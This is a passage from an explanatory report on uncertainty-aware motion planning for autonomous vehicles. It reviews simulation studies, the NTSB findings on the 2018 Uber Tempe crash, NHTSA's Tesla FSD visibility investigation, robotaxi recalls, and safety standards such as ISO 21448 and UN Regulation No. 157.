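Planners can use uncertainty about an object's position by keeping further away from it. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the object's centre lies within this distance of its estimated position with probability P:

distance = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − P))

For a probability of 95% and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the distance is 1.22 metres. The planner adds the size of the two vehicles and keeps the car outside the resulting area. If the true standard deviation is 1 metre, the same distance covers only 53% of cases, although the planner calculated it to cover 95%.

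Overstated uncertainty can stop a car unnecessarily. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) enlarges each obstacle on every side by a chosen quantile of its position error. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres both along and across the road, and the two errors are independent, the 95% margin is 0.67 metres. If a parked van leaves a gap of 2.7 metres, the margin reduces it to 2.03 metres, and a car 1.9 metres wide can still pass. If the detector reports twice the standard deviation, the margin doubles and the gap shrinks to 1.36 metres, so the car waits behind the van.

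The paper mainly proposes dealing only with uncertainty that affects the plan. The software samples possible positions for each obstacle and calculates how much better the plan would be if the positions were known. If the plan's penalty score is 10 with the enlarged obstacles and averages 6 with the sampled positions, the expected gain is 40%. The car queries a larger model on a remote server only if the gain is high enough and the answer should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

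This procedure can start only after an obstacle has been detected. In the paper's tests in the CARLA driving simulator, the car's own detector recognized 71% of unknown objects in the validation images but only 61% in the test images, which contained different kinds of unknown objects.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, lists systems that use explicit probabilities, systems that pass the perception network's internal features directly to the software that predicts how road users will move, and systems that remove or bypass error-prone steps such as tracking. Engineers can check a probability against outcomes much more easily than they can check an internal feature.

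### What closed-loop tests found

In an open-loop test, the software plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and each plan starts from the car's recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own plan, so a late reaction affects everything afterward. Closed-loop tests are therefore better evidence about safety. The cleanest design would use the same detector, planner and scenes throughout and change only the uncertainty the planner receives.

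Early work used uncertainty as a warning. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues studied networks that drive directly from camera images and found that the networks' uncertainty could predict crashes in simulation up to five seconds in advance. In 2022, Ivanovic and colleagues passed a detector's class probabilities to HAICU, a network that predicts the movements of other road users. If the detector is unsure whether an object is a cyclist or a pedestrian, HAICU receives both probabilities instead of a single label.

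In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested whether using class probabilities helps a car to drive. They compared HAICU with Trajectron++, a network of almost the same design that does not use class probabilities. They trained both on real driving data that included class probabilities, then connected each to the same planner in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator in which other road users react to the car. A third version assumed that every road user would keep its current speed and direction.

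In the table, progress is the distance covered relative to a human driver. Time to collision is the number of seconds before the car would hit something if everyone kept their current speed, so a higher value is safer. The score is nuPlan's overall rating, from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 3 s ahead: progress | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Planning 3 s ahead: time to collision (s) | 0.89 | 1.44 | 0.71 |
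| Planning 3 s ahead: score | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Planning 8 s ahead: progress | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Planning 8 s ahead: time to collision (s) | 1.19 | 2.52 | 1.69 |
| Planning 8 s ahead: score | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the best score and the longest time to collision at both planning distances. Only its lead over Trajectron++ in the 8-second score is large compared with the statistical error. The times to collision are much less certain. The 8-second values of 1.19 and 2.52 seconds have standard errors of 0.40 and 0.65 seconds. Shah and colleagues did not report how many collisions occurred.

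A more serious limitation is that nuPlan provides no class probabilities, so HAICU ran in the driving test without the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. The results may show that training with class uncertainty produces a better predictor, but they cannot show that a detector's uncertainty helped the car avoid anyone.

Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better predicted distributions, as measured by the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and argue that these matter more for planning than accurate positions. The constant-speed version is evidence against this, because it drove much better than Trajectron++ despite having by far the worst NLL at 8 seconds (1,720, compared with 3.29 for Trajectron++ and 1.95 for HAICU). Its predicted positions at 8 seconds were the most accurate. HAICU and Trajectron++ had the same calibration error, 0.13.

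A second experiment comes closer to changing only the uncertainty. The researchers scaled the variances of HAICU's predictions before passing the predictions to the planner, and left the predicted positions unchanged. Scaling the variances by 1/4 halves the distance the planner adds for uncertainty, and scaling them by 5 multiplies it by about 2.2.

| Variance multiplied by | Progress | Time to collision (s) | Score |
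|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.70 | 2.27 | 0.76 |
| 1/3 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.19 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.83 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.04 | 0.64 |

Smaller variances let the car make more progress and slightly improved the score, which suggests that HAICU's uncertainty estimates were too high. Larger variances lowered the score without lengthening the time to collision. The experiment supports the claim that excessive uncertainty worsens driving more strongly than the claim that the right amount makes it safer. For Trajectron++, no factor raised the score above 0.58.

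### Simulations that count collisions

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, simulated a car meeting another vehicle at a four-way intersection without traffic lights. Their software estimates the probability that the other vehicle will go straight, turn left or turn right, and predicts a path for each. For the closest approach on each path, it calculates:

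collision probability = 1 − Φ(d ÷ σ)

Here d is the expected gap between the vehicles, σ is the combined standard deviation of their positions along the line between them, and Φ gives the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below a value. With a gap of 2 metres, the probability is 2.3% if the standard deviation is 1 metre and 0.6% if it is 0.8 metres. The car gives way if the probability exceeds 1%, so it would stop in the first case and drive on in the second.

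The car had no collisions in the simulated encounters, while a planner that treated the predicted path as certain collided in 36% of them and one that put the uncertainty directly into its optimization collided in 10%. The researchers also removed one source of uncertainty at a time from their own system, which is a more informative test because the planners differ in more than their treatment of uncertainty. The system became worse at avoiding collisions whether they removed uncertainty about the other driver's intention, the other vehicle's future path or the car's own position.

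This is the strongest simulated evidence that planning with uncertainty prevents collisions. But the uncertainty covered only where the two vehicles were and what the other one would do, not detection scores or missed objects. The decision also uses only the most likely manoeuvre. A 30% chance that the other vehicle will turn across the car's path affects the decision only indirectly, because doubt about the manoeuvre widens the estimated spread of that vehicle's position.

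*Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) found a similar trade-off in a planner that predicts other drivers' intentions. When the planner treated its predictions as certain, cars drove faster, but fewer reached their destinations. Accounting for the uncertainty reduced collisions and kept most of the gain in speed.

Two studies of end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a planned path, report large improvements in open-loop tests. In *UncAD* (2025), planned paths left the drivable area 27% less often when the network estimated the uncertainty of its own road map. *UnsDrive* (2026) cut the collision rate by nearly 75% with three changes, only one of which was choosing among possible paths by their uncertainty. It also reports that the network drove better in closed-loop tests when given an occupancy map that allows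 for unknown objects.

Better perception does not necessarily help the planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, one planner completed only 56.8% of its closed-loop tests without a collision or other failure even when it received the true objects in the cameras' view, so better detection could not have fixed most of its failures. Another planner completed 89.7%, and better detections did help it, mainly by reducing collisions.

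*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) finds that driving models that also produce written reasoning can detect a hazard without acting on it. In simulated scenes with an obstacle, the planned path hit the obstacle in 58.1% of cases at locations like those in training and in 65.0% at new ones. The failure got worse in a closed-loop test, where the model could replan as the car approached. A correct warning would not help such a system much unless separate software applied the brakes.

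*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) shows what a good test of uncertainty could measure. On 155 simulated routes, each driven three times, it counted missed braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. All the cars had the same camera, detector and braking software, and differed only in which parts of the image the detector examined. Choosing those parts according to what would affect the planner led to the fewest cases of missed braking and unnecessary hard braking. The paper cautions that the experiment "characterizes braking behavior, not driving safety".

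None of these driving tests used ProbEn or another ensemble of detectors for different sensors. The evidence for such ensembles comes from detection benchmarks. A test designed like the one in *Check Your Blind Spots* could compare ProbEn's scores with recalibrated ones, or with scores from non-maximum suppression (NMS), while keeping everything else the same.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself using lidar, radar and cameras, with a safety operator on board. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what the software recorded.

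The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept changing its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
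| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it repeatedly predicted that a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane was standing still. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she was travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

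The software first classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 50 metres away. That was early enough for the car to stop. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, and within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph (72 km/h).

The car's emergency response also failed. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that case, the software was designed to slow the car gradually instead of braking as hard as it could.

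By then, the speed of impact depended heavily on how quickly the car was allowed to increase its braking. If the car had started to brake at 1.2 seconds within its limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking at her phone. The agency also criticized Uber's safety culture and found that switching off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking had removed a layer of protection.

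The changing labels indicated class uncertainty that the path prediction could have used. If the software had carried forward a probability for each class, it would not have needed to discard her earlier positions when the most likely class changed. Uber chose a simpler fix and kept the positions of every tracked object regardless of its class. It also added crossing outside a crosswalk to the possible goals for pedestrians and removed the one-second delay.

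Uber simulated the crash with the new software and reported that the car would have recognized the pedestrian 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

### Tesla's driving software in reduced visibility

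A current US investigation concerns whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its perception has become unreliable. FSD is driver-assistance software that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. It includes a system that is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and to warn the driver.

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system did not detect common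 conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found other crashes in Tesla's responses where the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024. Its own analysis suggests that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

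NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for much of the evidence that a safety claim about uncertainty would need. Tesla has to explain how the software identifies reduced visibility, and the request gives confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples. Tesla also has to state how long the software takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, how long after an alert it disengages, and whether the car slows down first. These times matter because even a perfectly calibrated estimate would not be enough if the driver had only half a second to react.

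By 6 August, NHTSA had extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The agency has not announced an outcome. In the nine crashes, warnings came late or not at all, but we cannot tell from them how often FSD recognized bad visibility in time, because successful warnings do not lead to crash reports.

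### Recalls and needless braking

The Zoox recall of July 2026, over robotaxis that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, concerns the same ability to recognize dangerous conditions. Other recalls involve decisions made after detection. In June 2024, Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis after one drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. Its software had assigned the pole a low "damage score", so it underestimated the harm of a collision. In the braking example, this would be like replacing the 100 units with 1, and a more accurate detection probability would not correct the error.

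Needless braking has also led to regulatory action. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles in August 2024 because they could brake hard unexpectedly. But in July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The harm from a false alarm depends on the speed, how hard the car brakes and how closely others follow, so a planner cannot treat it as a constant.

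### Why fleet statistics cannot settle the question

Crash rates for a driverless fleet measure the whole system. If a company's cars crash less often than human drivers, the reason could be the sensors, the planner, the maps, the choice of roads, help from remote staff or avoiding heavy fog. To isolate the effect of uncertainty estimates, a company would have to randomly assign, across similar cars and trips, two versions of the software that differ only in whether the planner receives the estimates.

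Even then, the test would need enormous distances because crashes are so rare. Suppose the relevant kind of crash happens once per million miles, and uncertainty estimates prevent 10% of such crashes. Each version would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly seven times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven by August 2026. If the estimates prevented half of the crashes, about 50 million miles per version would be enough. Simulations can include many more dangerous situations, but their results depend on how realistic the simulated sensor data are.

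Comparing crash rates before and after a software update doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty estimates, because an update usually changes many other things, and the weather and routes change as well.

Public crash data also have gaps. NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of the crashes it is investigating. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal records but noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. A record that the software was engaged does not show which objects it detected, with what confidence, or how the planner responded. Investigators could answer such questions about the Tempe crash only because Uber gave NTSB the car's internal data.

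### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to distinguish a pedestrian in glare. Manufacturers have to look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and test the remaining risk, including risk from situations nobody has thought of. Patel and Jung designed their study of false lidar detections to support this kind of analysis.

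ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including errors that come from training data or from the limits of a trained model. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. If that argument relies on a detector's confidence, the company has to provide evidence that the confidence is reliable. None of the three sets a maximum calibration error or requires a particular method such as an ensemble.

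UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, comes closer to a direct requirement. The system must have strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that reduce the range of its sensors. The regulation's examples include slowing down, handing control back to the driver and refusing to switch on. A manufacturer could meet this requirement by monitoring visibility, without estimating the uncertainty of individual detections.

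The United States had no required safety standard for automated driving systems when NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, and companies could choose whether to submit a safety assessment. NHTSA can still order action on a safety defect, which is the basis for its Tesla investigation. In 2024 it issued a standard for automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Test results depend on whether a car brakes for vehicles and pedestrians and avoids braking hard when nothing is in the way, regardless of the confidence its detector reports.
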